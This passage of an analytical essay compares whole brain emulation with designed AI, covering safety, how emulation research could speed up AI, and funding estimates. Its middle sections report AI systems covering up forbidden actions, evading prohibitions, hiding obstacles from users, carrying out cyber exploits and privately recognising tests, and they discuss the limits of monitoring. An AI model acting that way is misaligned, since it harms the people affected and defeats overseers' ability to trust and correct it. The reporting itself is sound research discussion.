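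Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If scans of a thousand people were already in storage when someone discovered the last update rule, emulations of all of them could start running at about the same time, given enough computers. If the rule were discovered before anyone had been scanned, the first person scanned might have no rivals except her own copies.

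They are most uncertain about computer security. An emulation needs processor time to run. If the owners of computers can protect their property, emulations have to pay for the time they use, and the technology seems comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, an emulation can multiply on other people's computers, and emulation is more likely to upset the balance between countries.

Eckersley and Sandberg argued that publishing emulation technology makes it safer if the computers that run emulations are secure, but may be more dangerous if they are deeply insecure, since thieves could use the technology too. They tentatively expected that the computers could be secure, so they favoured open research and open-source software.

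That is harder to believe in 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement from Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) mentions that AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems. An emulation project would have to defend itself against AI attackers as well as human ones.

An emulation's size would give it some protection from theft. A thief would need about a month to copy Irena's 3.5 petabytes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and then tens of thousands of chips to run her. Emulated people would also want strict policing of large computers, because anyone who stole a copy could do anything to it. But security can't protect a copy from the company or government that owns the computer, and an owner who wanted an army of loyal copies would already have a copy to start from.

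### Compared with the AI we have

Salamon argued that emulation would be safer than a mind that might have almost any values. Language models learn from human writing, and their makers then train them to behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers whether to choose what the AI model Claude 3 Opus would want or what a median human would want, if each knew more and had thought for longer. evhub finds it a close call and would probably pick Claude.

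An emulation project would choose someone better than the median human, so this doesn't show that designed AI is safer than a good emulation. evhub also remained very worried about future models. But if the choice is even close, there are ways to get something like human values into a computer without copying a brain.

There was more reason to worry in 2026. Besides the cyber exploits, Lindsey reports that AI systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the misbehaviour that the company tests for in its latest models, including getting round explicit prohibitions, hiding obstacles from users, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. Human employees also do such things, and an emulated employee might too.

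One argument for preferring designed AI is that engineers can see into a language model much better than anyone can see into a person. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) provides good evidence for this. The method uses two copies of a model. One learns to describe a pattern of the model's internal activity in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards closer reconstructions, so the description has to contain useful information about the pattern. When Anthropic's researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output, whereas employers have no comparable way to detect a job applicant's unspoken beliefs.

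But this is still far from understanding a model. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now gives priority to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Such research has become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra is harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor by reading its reasoning. Anthropic already monitors its AI with tools that read a model's internal activity, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

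Some researchers are more hopeful about interpretability. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses the company Goodfire's estimate that about 90 percent of the units it examined in one language model have one main function. thezvi considers this important but doesn't think it means anyone will solve interpretability soon.

So engineers can inspect the workings of language models better than those of living people, though not well enough to be sure what a model will do. The comparison is a little unfair to emulation, because researchers could also read every number in Irena's brain model, but they wouldn't have the tools to interpret them. Anthropic's method takes copies of a model that can already write and retrains them to describe the model's internal activity. To do the same with Irena, researchers would have to retrain copies of her, which nobody knows how to do and which might be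 wrong to try.

With Irena, on the other hand, we could draw on what we know about people. Her students can tell when she is tired or offended, and have a good idea of what she will do next, without knowing anything about her neurons. This knowledge would become less useful as her life became less like theirs. AI developers have a similar problem. OpenAI says a central question is how well its measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations. In one of its studies, models especially prone to "metagaming", or thinking about what a test was meant to check, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The researchers had expected the reverse. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

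A perfect copy of a well-chosen person would probably be safer than a designed AI of the same ability, at least until somebody edited it. But the first emulations are unlikely to be perfect, and by the time they exist, researchers will have had many more years to study and improve designed AI. Salamon's plan also uses emulations to build AGI, so even if the emulations behaved well, the world would still have to get through a second transition, to AGI.

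### A specimen of human values

An emulation might be useful even if nobody trusted it with any power. Researchers could study it to learn about human values, and use what they learned to decide what a designed AI should aim for. For example, they might ask the emulated person's opinion of a plan, or tell an AI to do what that person would approve of after thinking about it for long enough.

This would take far fewer emulations than a research team would, so the cost matters less. But people disagree about what is good, and one pianist can't represent everyone's views. Emulating each additional person would require destroying another brain.

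There are easier ways to find out what people value than emulating a brain. Researchers can interview people, survey them and watch them make choices in experiments, without harming them. Language models have also learned a great deal about human values from what people have written. Neuroscientists can learn much of how the brain's reward circuits give rise to values from the research that would have to come before a complete emulation. All these sources are available now, whereas the first emulation will probably arrive after the first AGI.

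Knowing what people value doesn't make an AI care about it, which is a weakness of relying on language models. Relying on a specimen has the same weakness, because an AI could learn to predict every judgement Irena would make and then use its predictions to manipulate her.

A specimen would still contain values that Irena had never put into words, which the cheaper sources can't offer. Researchers could also restart her from the same moment and ask the same question in a hundred ways, to find out which of her opinions depended on the wording. This wouldn't work with a living person, because she would remember the first version of the question when she heard the second.

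In principle, they could also find out what she would think after reflecting for centuries. But at five times human speed, a thousand years of reflection would take her 200 years. Errors in her update rules would build up, and nobody could tell their effects from wisdom, because no human has ever reflected for a thousand years.

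## Whether emulation research speeds up AI

The hope that an emulated person would be a safe general intelligence depends on somebody finishing the emulation. A project that stops halfway has no emulated person, but it does have models of neurons, maps of parts of the cortex and perhaps some of the rules by which the brain learns. An AI company could use these results even if it had no interest in emulating anyone, so research meant to make AI safer might bring dangerous AI sooner.

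### The brain's methods without the person

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom raised the worry that research towards emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first. Much of that research also advances brain-inspired AI, which needs to reproduce less of the brain. According to Eth, Bostrom ranks brain-inspired AI as less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

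His first reason is that a system borrowed from the brain would be messier than one that engineers designed, so it would be harder to give it whatever values they chose. His second is that it would not start with the values, including compassion, that an emulation would get from Irena. The emulation would be at least as messy, but nobody would have to put values into it.

Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, with an AI's similarity to the human brain on the horizontal axis and its expected safety on the vertical axis. Safety falls at first as engineers borrow more from the brain, then rises steeply once the copy is close enough to include a person's values. So someone who thinks emulation is the safest kind of AGI might still prefer to fund designed AI if money for emulation is likely to run out near the curve's lowest point.

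The point about messiness is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2014. Designed AI is now messy too, since engineers can't fully explain the language models they train. Brain-inspired AI is also less likely to arrive as a separate kind of machine. If neuroscientists discovered a better learning method, AI companies would probably add it to the capable systems they already have. The danger would then be that AI suddenly becomes more capable before anyone has learned to control it.

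### What an unfinished project leaves behind

Critics of emulation research have turned Bostrom's worry into a more general argument. They use "partial brain emulation" to mean anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, and often the tools and knowledge needed to build it. An accurate simulation of one neuron over a long period would count, even though it couldn't speak or think.

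The argument begins with the number of separate problems that emulation has to solve. To emulate Irena, a team needs her wiring, the chemistry of her synapses, the equations for fast signals and the update rules for slow changes, in every region of her brain. Some of these are much easier to get than others, because scientists can study common cells more easily than rare ones, and changes that take a second more easily than changes that take a week. The team will therefore solve some of its problems many years before the rest. The argument depends on the research producing usable results before it is nearly complete, and brain science has advanced piece by piece.

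Some pieces of emulation research could be valuable to AI developers. Suppose the team discovers how one kind of cortical neuron changes its connections, but not how hormones alter the process. Irena's emulation would slowly stop resembling her, because it needs the mechanism her brain uses. An AI company only needs something that works, so it might be able to put the rule into its own network and let training make up for what was missing.

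Even emulating animals could help someone build AI. A careful team would emulate a mouse before a person, and few people expect an emulated mouse to take over the world. But while the team worked on larger brains, somebody else could enlarge the model of the mouse's cortex many times and train it on tasks that no mouse has ever faced.

The knowledge would also be hard to contain. Researchers change jobs, and people who hear that something is possible are more likely to try it. AI companies have the staff and computers to turn a hint into a working system. The critics see a precedent in AI safety research, where they think researchers who worked openly on how AI functions have helped make AI more capable without solving alignment.

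The critics therefore conclude that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems in brain emulation would be quite bad, but that a finished emulation would be well worth its risks.

A little algebra shows what the conclusion depends on. Let *q* be the probability that a project gets far enough to help AI developers, and *p* the probability that it gets that far and also finishes. If the partial results do harm *H* and the finished emulation does good *B*, the project is worth starting only if

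p × B > q × H, or equivalently p/q > H/B

The ratio *p*/*q* is the chance that a project will finish, given that it has already become useful to AI developers. If that chance is 1 in 20, a finished emulation has to do more than 20 times as much good as the partial results do harm. A project that produces nothing useful to AI developers is harmless by this calculation, so the objection applies most strongly to talented, well-funded teams.

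The argument is weakest on the size of *H*. The critics acknowledge that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, but say this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. That may be true, but then we can't use the past to estimate how much harm to expect. Many partial results might also be useless to AI companies. A model that reproduces a neuron's chemistry could be far too slow for a commercial system. And a complete record of a piece of brain might reveal no more about intelligence than the numbers inside a language model do, although an AI company could still try training the piece without understanding it, as it does with its own models.

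Some supporters of emulation reply that AI companies are already improving their systems quickly, so a few ideas from neuroscience would make little difference. This reply is harder to defend for anyone who wants emulated people to outthink AI. If the brain can do something important that AI can't, a team that emulates the brain will eventually put that ability into a computer, where others may copy it. The reply works better for those who want an emulation for its human motives, or who want Irena back, because they don't need the emulation to be more capable than AI.

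It also works less well if governments have paused AI development. Emulation researchers might then be among the few people still allowed to study how intelligence works, and each learning rule they discovered would make the pause harder to maintain.

### Secrecy, and copying without looking

A single large project could prevent leaks by keeping everything secret until its emulation was running. The critics doubt that such a project could last the many years the work would take. A one-year scan alone would take more than a thousand laboratory workers, all of whom would know something worth leaking. A project small enough to keep a secret might be too cut off from other scientists to work out how to emulate a brain.

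Another suggestion is to copy the brain without trying to learn anything from it. The team would scan Irena, run the model and destroy its notes if the model failed. This might work with a scanner that recorded every atom in her brain and a computer that could simulate them all. In practice, the team would have to leave out details to save effort. It would build models of single neurons, test them in small networks and use machine learning where it lacked measurements, and each of these steps produces a partial emulation. Even if the team never built a partial emulation, a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, probably much sooner.

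A more selective project could avoid the update rules, which an AI developer would probably want most, but its emulation would then be frozen. The critics compare an emulated person who is accurate for one minute to a language model, and see little use in building such an emulation when language models already exist. A frozen Irena could still help a neurologist study a seizure, so the comparison is a fairer objection to plans for AI safety than to medical uses.

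The critics also say when they would be wrong. Emulation research might do more good than harm under any of these conditions:

- Emulation turns out to be fairly easy, or there is a direct route to it that produces nothing useful on the way.
- A frozen emulation is easy to make and good enough for what people want from it.
- AI developers find partial results much harder to use than the critics expect.
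- Another group has already discovered how the brain learns but has not yet turned the discovery into a dangerous AI. An emulation project could then add little to the danger, and it might be worth racing to finish.
- The research is of a kind, such as mapping connections, that doesn't reveal how the brain learns.

### Probes for a living brain

Eth accepts Bostrom's ranking of brain-inspired AI and looks for a technology that would help emulation more. He proposes nanoscale neural probes, which would be small enough to record what happens inside and between the cells of a living brain. Nobody had developed them when he wrote in 2017, but he imagined using many at once to find out how whole circuits work.

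Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because so much of the brain's work happens at scales smaller than a cell. Neurons calculate in their branches as well as their cell bodies. They communicate with about 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common chemicals, and can affect each other through electric fields. No existing method can record all of this in a living brain, so he doubts that Sandberg and Bostrom's combination of scanning and laboratory experiments would be enough.

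Engineers building brain-inspired AI could manage without the probes. They need general principles, and where they don't know how the brain does something, they can write an algorithm that does the same job. Better probes would therefore help emulation more than they would help brain-inspired AI. For the same reason, Eth thinks it may be dangerous if the rest of neuroscience gets far ahead of the probes.

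One objection is that the probes would also help brain-inspired AI, and might let it overtake designed AI. Eth answers that the effect depends on how far apart the expected arrival dates are. Suppose that without probes we expect designed AI in 2040, brain-inspired AI in 2060 and emulation in 2063, with each date uncertain by a decade or so. If probes bring brain-inspired AI forward by three years and emulation by six, we expect both in 2057. Emulation then has an even chance of arriving before brain-inspired AI, which we still expect 17 years after designed AI. The probability that brain-inspired AI comes first of the three may therefore fall, even though the probes make it arrive earlier.

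This argument is clever, but it treats the three kinds of AI as if they developed separately. Probes that recorded how synapses change in a living brain would supply the data needed for the update rules, and an AI company could build what it learned from that data into the systems it already sells. This could happen even if brain-inspired AGI didn't come first. Eth supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. Designed AI is now so far ahead that this condition is easy to meet, but meeting it no longer removes much of the danger.

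### Mapping instincts

Some AI safety researchers defend one part of emulation research, mapping the brain's connections, because they expect it to improve safety much more than it advances AI capabilities. They think the cortex and a few other large regions are general learning systems, guided by rewards and discomforts from the hypothalamus and brainstem, the regions behind our instincts. An AI company would mainly want to know how the cortex learns, while someone trying to make a brain-like AI kind would want to know what makes people feel compassion.

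A map of the cortex shows the result of learning. It is like a file containing the settings of a trained AI model, which records what the model has learned but doesn't include the program that trained it. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, for example, could learn to avoid a smell only after they added a learning rule to its connectome.

Scientists also already know a great deal about the cortex, from many thousands of studies and from MICrONS, a project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. GeekWire reports that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, helped pay for MICrONS partly because it wanted new strategies for AI. Clay Reid, a scientist on the project, described the map as possible inspiration for "new architectures for machine learning". A map of the whole brain would contain much more cortex, but it might not teach us much more about how cortex learns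 than a cubic millimetre can.

In the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, the wiring may be most of what researchers need. These regions contain perhaps a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers work out about ten groups a year in detail, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A map would show which groups connect to which, and so which ones deserve study first. The map alone wouldn't identify the circuit for compassion, and a mouse's map might be a poor guide to humans, whose social instincts may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

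If this account of the brain is right, it matters a great deal which parts we understand first. Engineers who understood the cortex first could build a powerful learning machine without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning regions, so we should expect to understand those first unless somebody funds work on the rest of the brain.

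Critics of emulation research object less to brain mapping than to the other parts of the research, but they worry that a published connectome would make it easier to build the partial emulations they fear. They also distrust promises of a large gain in safety in return for slightly faster AI. In their view, people have often made such promises, the results have been bad, and funders couldn't tell in advance that they would be. Defenders answer that nobody can do useful alignment work without some risk of speeding up AI, and that each proposal has to be judged by what it would reveal.

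A map of the brain is different from a learning rule, which is a good reason to treat mapping as one of the safer parts of the field. The promised benefit of mapping is less certain, because it depends on future AI having something like the brain's reward system, and today's most capable systems owe little to the brain. The benefit may also come too late, since an optimistic date for even a basic human connectome is around 2040 and many forecasts put AGI earlier.

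### A day for $100 million

The history of AI gives a rough idea of how much difference emulation research might make. By one count, neuroscience clearly inspired two of 20 major innovations in the field from 1958 to 2022: the neural network itself and the convolutional network, which recognises patterns in images. Another five have weak connections to neuroscience. The remaining 13 have none, and they include backpropagation, the method that adjusts a network's connections during training, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

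Even the weak connections may overstate how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. Temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward, dates from 1988. Neuroscientists reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons signal a similar error, so the algorithm came first and helped them understand the brain.

Suppose that neuroscience will contribute a fraction *f* of the progress made in the *T* years before AGI, which brings AGI forward by about *f* × *T* years. If the world spends *S* dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience, an investment of *I* dollars accounts for a share *I*/(*S* × *T*) of that effect. The investment therefore brings AGI forward by

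f × T × I/(S × T) = f × I/S years

The number of years until AGI arrives cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but also makes the investment a smaller share of the total.

A reasonable central value for *f* is 3 percent, given how little AI has taken from neuroscience in the past 15 years. Spending on neuroscience that bears on how the brain computes is roughly $1–2 billion a year. With *S* at $1.4 billion, an investment of $100 million in emulation gives 0.03 × 0.1/1.4, about 0.002 years, or less than a day. Lower and higher assumptions give a range from about five hours to four days.

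The calculation can also allow for a rare breakthrough. If there is a 20 percent chance each decade that neuroscientists discover something that saves AI developers five years, their work saves one year per decade on average. That raises *f* to 10 percent and the result to between two and three days.

These figures are more useful for judging a modest grant than for judging the critics' argument. An average of one day could mean that AGI will certainly come a day sooner, or that it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming five years sooner. The critics worry about the second kind of case. The formula also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as a dollar spent on other neuroscience. A team trying to discover how neurons learn might help AI ten times as much, in which case the $100 million would bring AGI about eight days sooner on average.

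We also can't scale up the result to estimate the effect of a project large enough to succeed. A programme costing tens of billions of dollars would be bigger than the rest of the field and would do things neuroscience has never done, so the field's past contribution to AI would be a poor guide to the programme's effect. The chance of finishing matters much more for a programme of that size.

### Flourish

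The critics fear that emulation researchers will speed up AI by accident, and one company is already trying to do so deliberately. Flourish, a start-up founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. According to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026), Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included GV, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

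Flourish hopes to cut the energy AI uses by more than a factor of ten. By its own figures, a graphics card in a data centre needs about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. i-SCOOP (2026) gives the company's target as 20 to 50 watts, about what a laptop uses. To learn how the brain uses so little energy, Flourish is setting up a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, where it will study cortical columns, the small cylinders of tissue that the Blue Brain Project once simulated. One of its neuroscientists has described the aim as finding the brain's "core algorithm", and the company expects a breakthrough within five years.

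The investment strongly supports one step in the critics' argument, that AI developers would use results from emulation research if they could get them. Investors have committed $500 million, five times the amount in the calculation above, to Flourish, a company looking for such results. If an emulation team published a cheaper way to image cortex or a better model of how synapses change, Flourish would have good reason to try it.

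The funding is much weaker evidence that the results would be useful. i-SCOOP notes that Flourish had no product or benchmark results when it raised the money. Investors in start-ups often accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of an enormous profit, so they may think the company will probably find nothing. Henry Markram also attracted large sums with a confident timetable, which he then missed.

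The defenders of mapping would expect Flourish to be disappointed by its microscopes, which show what a piece of cortex has learned but not how it learned. But the company plans many other experiments, and Deutscher reports that it also wants to put a model that can "learn continuously" on consumer devices. Neither a frozen emulation nor GPT-5 could learn this way. A discovery about how neurons learn could therefore help both an emulation team and an AI company, and the AI company could use it without waiting for a brain scan.

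Flourish also changes how much harm an emulation project could do. It has its own laboratory and may make the important discoveries even if nobody tries to emulate a person. Stopping emulation research would then delay those discoveries very little. If Flourish fails after five years and $500 million, that will be some evidence that the brain's methods are harder to extract than the critics suppose. If it succeeds, emulation researchers will have fewer discoveries left to reveal, and they may be able to use Flourish's discovery to help an emulated Irena learn something new.

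## Which should come first and what to fund

Flourish and the large AI companies will probably carry on whatever supporters of emulation decide. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while hundreds of billions go to AI. So funders can at most affect which arrives first and how soon, rather than choose between a world with AGI and a world with emulation. They need to know what an extra $10 million or $100 million would do.

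### Two dangerous transitions

Emulation could be safer than designed AI and still be the wrong thing to build first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that a world with emulations could still develop AI, which he expects to be more powerful in the end. Mature AI, by contrast, would make emulation obsolete except as a way to preserve particular people. Humanity may therefore have to survive two dangerous transitions if emulation comes first, but only one if AI does.

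Let *a* be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if it comes first. Let *u* be the probability that the arrival of emulation causes one, and *b* the probability that AI does so in a world that has already come through the arrival of emulation. Emulation first is safer if

u + (1 − u) × b < a

The factor (1 − *u*) is there because AI is a further danger only if the world has survived emulation.

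Suppose that *a* is 30 percent, *u* is 5 percent, and having emulations halves the danger from AI, so that *b* is 15 percent. The total risk with emulation first is 5 percent plus 0.95 × 15 percent, or about 19 percent, which is much lower than the 30 percent risk with AI first. Now suppose that *a* is only 6 percent. With the same *u* and the same halving, the total risk with emulation first is 5 percent plus 0.95 × 3 percent, or about 8 percent, so AI should come first. The two orders are equally dangerous when *a* is about 9.5 percent.

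These probabilities are invented, but they show why Bostrom thinks emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about how biological humans would manage the arrival of AI. Halving the risk from AI achieves more when that risk is large.

It is hard to say whether emulations would halve it. Bostrom thinks they would probably help, because a large population of fast emulations would be less outmatched by a new AI than we would. Like Salamon, he adds that the leading project's emulations could use its head start to work on safety. But his example of a six-month lead would give emulations running at five times human speed only two and a half years of working time. Bostrom also warns that emulation could set off a new technology race, which would make it harder to solve the AI control problem before the second transition.

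Some people expect emulation to change the world more gradually than AI would, leaving more time to react. Bostrom isn't sure, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, suggests that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. For example, a brain model might start behaving like the person whose brain was scanned only when researchers find the last missing update rule.

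The comparison between *a* and *b* also has to allow for time. Bostrom expects AI to become less dangerous over several decades, as researchers learn how to control it. If putting emulation first delayed AI by 20 years, the delay alone might make AI safer. That added safety counts as a benefit of emulation only if there was no other way to get the delay.

### Speeding up the safer technology

Bostrom argues that governments and funders should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that could destroy humanity, and speed up those that reduce such dangers. He calls this differential technological development and applies it to superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but not the other way around. Getting superintelligence first may therefore be better, even if it is more dangerous, because people would then face only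 one of the risks at full strength.

Even if people will eventually develop every important technology, funding can still affect when each one arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. Scientists often object that such steering is futile because somebody will develop any technology that is possible, but Bostrom notes that they almost never raise this objection to proposals to increase their funding.

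That answers the general objection well, but emulation's supporters face a more specific one. To change the order of two technologies, a funder has to close the gap between them, and the gap between AI and emulation is now very large. Bostrom saw this problem in 2014. He thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who expected the two to arrive at about the same time, was very pessimistic about people learning to control AI, was not too worried about brain-inspired AI or a second transition, and wanted superintelligence neither very early nor very late. He was confident emulation was at least 15 or 20 years away, so work on it would matter mainly if AI was slow to arrive.

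Because AI has not been slow, supporters of emulation would probably have to achieve it at least a decade before Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s for it to come before AGI. Money alone can't speed it up that much quickly, because training researchers and building laboratories takes time. djbinder expects even $1 billion, 10 to 50 times the field's current annual spending, to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

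An emulation programme is unlikely to change which technology comes first, so its expected benefit is small. In the example where AI is very dangerous, putting emulation first lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points, but a programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the order lowers it by only about 0.01 points on average. In the other 999 cases AI still comes first, and the programme may have given AI companies something useful, such as a learning rule. If that raises the risk by even 0.02 points, the programme does more harm than good.

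So the hope of getting emulation first is a good reason to fund it only if AI development is halted for long enough.

### What $100 million buys in a pause

djbinder also thinks that a halt gives emulation its best chance to matter. Without one, emulations would arrive after AGI and be worse than AI at almost any work. With one, governments would recognise that further AI development was dangerous and stop it worldwide, and people might build emulations and use them to reduce the danger before the moratorium broke down.

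djbinder's calculation starts with how much sooner emulations would be ready because of an investment made before AGI. It assumes that they take about 12 months to build once AGI exists, and that the work before then saves very little of that time. The hardest part is learning the update rules, which djbinder thinks nobody can do without something close to AGI, and an AGI could soon redo most of the rest.

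| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before AGI | Share paid for by an extra $100 million | Months the whole field saves | Months the $100 million saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The last column changes little over the first ten years because a longer wait gives the field more time to produce something useful but shrinks the investor's share of the work. djbinder uses 0.3 months, or about nine days.

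Nine days matter only if the moratorium happens to collapse during them. If it lasts longer, the emulations are ready in time without the investment. If it collapses earlier, they are too late even with it. Suppose that the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, that emulations take *T* months, and that the investment makes them ready Δ months sooner. The probability that the moratorium is still in force after *t* months is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The probability that it collapses in the gap is therefore

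e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when *h* is 1/*T*, which means the moratorium lasts on average as long as the emulations take to build. It then equals Δ/(e × *T*). If Δ is 0.3 and *T* is 12, that is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent.

djbinder lowers this to 0.3 percent, since nobody can arrange for a moratorium to have the ideal length. That is not especially pessimistic. By the same formula, the investment would do at least this well if the expected length of the moratorium were anywhere between about four months and seven years.

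The calculation then needs three more guesses. djbinder gives a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would make the world safer in a way that nothing cheaper could. If they are, there is a 10 percent chance that politics allows a moratorium. And if both are true, having emulations before the moratorium collapses lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future, by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. Multiplying everything together gives

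0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

Spending $100 million lowers the risk by about three in a million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. djbinder concludes that investing in emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective.

### Which guesses matter most

djbinder multiplies these numbers together, so changing any one of them by a factor of ten, such as the chance of a moratorium or the number of months saved, changes the result by a factor of ten. If emulations were certain to be useful, the result would be 3 basis points per billion dollars. If the chance were only 1 percent, it would be 0.03.

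The two 10 percent figures are the most doubtful, because there is little evidence for either. Setting both to 50 percent gives 7.5 basis points per billion, and setting both to 1 percent gives 0.003, so people who agree about all the neuroscience can differ by a factor of 2,500 over the value of the same grant. The 10 points of risk are less likely to be far too low, because djbinder already calls that figure generous, and ten times as much would mean that a catastrophe was certain without emulations and impossible with them.

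An investor should worry much more about a moratorium that is too short than about one that is too long. If the moratorium is ten times as stable as in the best case, lasting ten years on average, the 0.9 percent drops to about 0.2 percent. If it is a tenth as stable, lasting about five weeks on average, the figure falls about 800-fold, because almost no such moratorium would last the year that the emulations need.

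The size of the grant also matters, because each additional dollar does less as the grant grows. djbinder estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, $100 million 0.3 months and $1 billion 0.5 months. The first $10 million yields 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, and djbinder thinks a grant of that size could be worth making. The next $90 million yields about 0.17 basis points per billion, and the following $900 million only about 0.02.

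The estimate may be too low because it counts the 12 months from when AGI already exists and assumes that people may use AGI for neuroscience during the moratorium. If governments stopped AI development before AGI existed, emulation might take 20 years, and early work would be worth more because no AGI would redo it. If $100 million brought such a project forward by one year, the best-case figure would be 1/(2.718 × 20), or 1.8 percent, twice djbinder's. But governments would have to maintain the moratorium for about 20 years while computers improved and emulation researchers learned more about how intelligence works.

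The calculation also leaves out any harm from speeding up AI, which djbinder considers negligible because $100 million would bring AGI forward by less than a day. But the benefit is tiny too. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point. Then losing about 0.8 of a day raises the risk by 0.2 basis points, seven times the benefit djbinder calculates. The harm and the benefit are equal if a year of preparation lowers the risk by about 0.14 points. So if a year's delay would make AI noticeably safer, the funding might increase the risk overall, unless the money goes to work that AI companies can't use.

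### The case made at the Foresight workshops

Participants in the Foresight Institute's 2023 and 2024 workshops were more hopeful. They wanted to apply differential technological development to emulation because forecasts for AGI had moved earlier. According to the institute, the 2023 participants considered the strategy viable only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and doing so would not create other risks or ethical problems.

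Three years later, the first condition is much harder to believe, and critics of emulation research dispute the third. Even participants in the 2023 workshop worried that a better understanding of human thought might speed up AI. The second condition is still largely untested, because hardly anyone has paid for a concerted effort. The workshop's prizes for the three projects that participants judged most promising were $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

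David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed a faster way to upload people, on the assumption that AI would leave only about ten years to do it. He suggested using expansion microscopy to identify the receptors at each synapse, experimenting on slices of human brain and lab-grown brain tissue, and having AI fill in whatever the scan could not measure. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue whose organiser arranged it because the plan seemed "huge if true" and few people knew about it.

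Another way to save time is to aim for less detail. A low-fidelity, or "lo-fi", emulation is a network trained on recordings of behaviour or brain activity. Byrnes's commenter proposed something similar with a filmed mouse. In the version from the 2023 workshop, a team would scan the mouse's brain to check the result, and test whether the model of a two-year-old mouse reacted to new tasks as the real mouse did. The proposers thought they could do this for about $10 million without fully understanding neuroscience.

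Rao reports that participants in 2024 thought a detailed human emulation would take about ten years of research and cost $2–4 billion. They estimated that a lo-fi emulation would take four years and $20 million for a mouse, five to six years and $100 million for a macaque, and seven years and $1–2 billion for a human. Rao calls these ballpark figures and notes that the participants did not all agree. The working group on lo-fi emulation gave a much longer estimate of up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model.

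A project that began now would finish in 2033 if it took seven years, which some forecasts suggest might be before AGI arrives. If it took 20 years, it would finish in 2046, around Schons's optimistic date for a more detailed emulation.

The shorter time would not help much if the result were not trustworthy. A network trained to act like Irena would be a designed AI that imitates her, perhaps reliably only in situations like those in the recordings. Participants listed unfamiliar situations among the risks of the lo-fi approach, and the group working on detailed emulation considered its own approach safer. With the lo-fi approach, there is therefore much less reason to expect an emulation to have human values.

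Lo-fi emulation may still be worth trying on mice. Foresight Institute planned a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse emulation, as well as a $20 million programme of grants and a grand prize. A prize costs its funder little unless somebody succeeds, and a successful emulation would be good evidence that the method works. But participants estimated that researchers could begin building empathy and other social traits directly into AI for $1 million over three years. If the aim is an AI with kinder motives, that is a twentieth of the price of the lo-fi mouse emulation.

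### Who would fund what

Few people recommend spending everything on AGI, but investors come close to doing so. Among researchers who have compared the two goals, Goertzel comes nearest to recommending it, since he wants a benevolent AGI first and expects it to deliver emulation later. Spending everything on AGI suits people who are optimistic about controlling AI, or who care only about abilities above the human level. It may also suit people who don't expect to live long. Bostrom observes that almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless something changes, so people who care mainly about those already living have a reason to hurry both technologies. *Superintelligence 27* adds that this reason weakens as other ways to extend life become more likely, because people then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

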